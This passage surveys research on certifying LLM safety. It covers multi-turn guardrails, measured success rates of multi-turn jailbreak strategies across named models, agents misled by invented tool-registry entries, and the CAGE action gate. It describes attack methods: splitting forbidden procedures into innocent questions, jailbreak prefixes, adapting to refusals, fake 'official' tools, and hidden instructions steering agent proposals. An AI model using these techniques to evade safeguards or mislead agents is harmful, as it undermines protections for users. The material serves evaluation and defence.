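A conversation can also become harmful without any single harmful reply. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes users who split a forbidden procedure into innocent-looking questions, or collect enough facts about a person to identify them. If the judge checks each reply separately, every turn can pass while the user obtains the whole procedure, so a guarantee of safety over ten turns would be true but would not cover this harm.

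In Liu and colleagues' definition, the state represents the whole history, so a judge could in principle consider earlier replies, but their default judge only searches for refusals and forbidden keywords. Mishra and colleagues compared judges that read whole conversations, using 750 gradual attacks and 222 harmless conversations, each with three user messages. Qwen3Guard, an open safety model, ranked a random attack above a random harmless conversation 99.7% of the time, and Llama Guard 3 did so 69.5% of the time. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have helped the judges tell them apart.

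Test data for such judges can be misleading in simpler ways too. Mishra and colleagues point out that in another collection, every gradual attack had three user messages and every other conversation had one, so a judge could get a perfect score just by counting messages.

### Measuring particular strategies

Nobody can yet bound the harm from every strategy, but an evaluator can measure how often a particular one succeeds. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this with distributions over whole conversations, as earlier certificates did with distributions of prompts.

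They use 68 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, each built around one harmful request. For each scenario, language models write less direct questions about related people and books, and the program keeps 100 of them. It links questions with similar embeddings to form a graph. A test conversation consists of five questions, which the program chooses by one of several strategies:

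- **Jailbreaks.** It picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak before each with probability 20%.
- **Linked questions.** It follows links through the graph and ends with a question close to the harmful request.
- **Reacting to refusals.** It tends to move towards the harmful request when the model answers and back towards safer questions when the model refuses.

Chaudhary and colleagues later wrote a version of the linked-question test as a program in Lumos. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each scenario and strategy, and GPT-4o judged whether a response was catastrophic. The table gives the median lower and upper ends of the 95% intervals for the cybercrime scenarios.

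| Model | Jailbreaks | Linked questions | Reacting to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

Reacting to refusals added almost nothing beyond the benefit of choosing the final question well. This strategy considers only whether each reply was a refusal, and it chooses from 100 prepared questions. A person or a language model that reads the full reply and writes a new question has far more information and far more questions to choose from.

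The lower end of each interval is also a lower bound on the risk from the best attacker, given the judge's verdicts, because an attacker who can choose any strategy does at least as well as one limited to a strategy in the table. The upper end is not an upper bound on that risk, so the intervals can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Conversations also revealed more risk than single questions. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower bound for conversations exceeded the success rate of single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 combinations of scenario and strategy. Part of the difference arises because a conversation has five chances to succeed. Five independent questions that each succeed 10% of the time would succeed at least once 41% of the time. Earlier turns also had an effect. In several published examples, a model refused a question asked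 alone but answered it at the end of a conversation.

### Choosing a tool

An agent selecting a tool outputs one name from a list, which is easier to judge than a long reply. But in an open registry, anyone can publish a tool and describe it however they like. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) measures how often agents still choose a suitable tool when a registry contains misleading entries.

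In the main tests, a search program picks the ten tools out of about 300 whose descriptions best match the request, and a language model agent chooses one. In each round, another language model sees which tool the agent chose in the previous round and adds up to five invented tools. Another program copies parameter formats from real tools and adds labels such as "v2" or "[official]". One invented tool, "TimeBridge Pro [official]", had no working function, but an agent chose it over a real booking tool in nine rounds out of ten.

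A trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in all ten rounds. After 1,000 trials with invented distractor tools, the 95% upper bound on the success rate was 0.20. An agent that chose correctly 85% of the time, independently in each round, would also reach about 0.20, so this rate does not mean that four choices in five are wrong. Without the invented tools, the lower bound on accuracy for a single choice was between 0.69 and 0.75 for the four models tested. The fairer comparison is with the upper bound after one round with the invented tools, which was 0.50.

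The upper bound after ten rounds was 0.37 when the inventing model did not see the agent's choices, compared with 0.20 when it did. Ensuring that the agent always had a suitable tool among its ten options raised the bound only to 0.43, so the search program was not the only weak point. The best of five defences raised the bound to 0.30. In an audit of 200 outcomes, the judge agreed with people 93% of the time, and correcting its false passes changed this result by at most 0.05.

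An upper bound on success is one-sided, like a lower bound on harm. It proves that the agent is unreliable in this registry, and a cleverer publisher could only make it less reliable, but it does not guarantee that the agent will choose well. Ghitu and Wicker's partition vote does guarantee that a tool choice will not change, but only against changes to the training data.

### Authorizing an action

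*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies whether an agent's proposed action is permitted when the tool result it is based on may be slightly wrong. It covers results with typed fields, meaning labels from fixed lists and numbers with a known meaning. For instance, a stale cache might attach the wrong source to a risk score, or the score might have changed since the tool computed it. CAGE allows an action only if the policy permits it for every plausible version of the result. In the main tests, that means every version with at most one such mislabelling and a limited change in the numbers.

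In one example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction because a credit check returned a risk score of 0.46. The policy allows scores up to 0.60 from a credit check but only 0.52 from a sanctions screen. The true score may differ from the recorded one by up to 0.10.

| Possible error | Source | Highest score | Limit | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Credit check | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
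| Wrong score | Credit check | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Wrong source | Sanctions screen | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | Sanctions screen | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

As with changed tokens and pixels, two separate certificates do not amount to a joint one, and this transaction would pass both. In this example, the same problem occurs for every recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. CAGE avoids it by listing all the plausible labels (between 8 and 18 in the main tests) and checking the full range of numbers for each one. If the policy consists of linear limits on the numbers, this check is exact and takes less than a microsecond.

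If nobody has written the policy as a program, CAGE trains a classifier to imitate it and certifies the classifier, so the certificate can be wrong where the classifier is wrong about the policy. In one test, 8.2% of the certified approvals violated the policy for some plausible version of the record.

The main comparison used 10,000 records based on real card transactions and a policy that Delattre and colleagues wrote themselves. In 6,032 cases, the policy permitted the action for the record as received but not for every plausible version of it. A check of the received record alone approved all of these cases, and a language model with 32 billion parameters approved 92%. The exact version of CAGE approved none. With CAGE, however, people have to review more cases. On ordinary card traffic, it cleared 57% of decisions without review.

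The certificate holds only if the real errors stay within the assumed limits. For card data, ordinary changes exceeded the limit of 0.10 after about ten seconds. As the system accepted older records, the share of wrong approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, all because of errors larger than the certificate covers. Delattre and colleagues showed that the dangerous combination of errors can occur under real rules, such as French income limits for social housing that vary by zone. They did not measure how common this combination is in deployed agents.

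### Typed values and prose

A program can list every plausible label in a record, and a limited change in a risk score has a clear meaning for the policy. Neither is true of prose, as the earlier certificates for edited text showed. Delattre and colleagues consider it infeasible to smooth a classifier of whole transcripts for similar reasons. A written policy also defines which actions are permitted, so the certificate doesn't depend on a judge to interpret the output.

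The guarantee from an exact check also holds over any number of decisions, because every approval is certain to satisfy the policy within the assumed limits. With a check based on random samples, each decision adds another chance of a false certificate. Delattre and colleagues note that the confidence of their smoothed version does not hold over a long deployment.

CAGE also ignores any free text that arrives with a record, so instructions hidden in that text cannot influence the approval. They can still influence the model's proposal, so an attacker may get the agent to propose an action that the policy permits but the user did not want, and the gate would approve it.

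Each approval also covers only one decision. If a policy allows payments up to $1,000, an agent can make ten payments of $900. An operator could prevent this by adding a running total to the record and having the policy limit it, but Delattre and colleagues do not certify multi-step execution or accumulation over turns.

Many actions also contain prose. A gate can check the recipient of an e-mail, the size of its attachment and the sender's permissions. But all of these can be correct when the message recommends cleaning a counter with bleach and ammonia, and detecting that danger requires a judge that reads the text.
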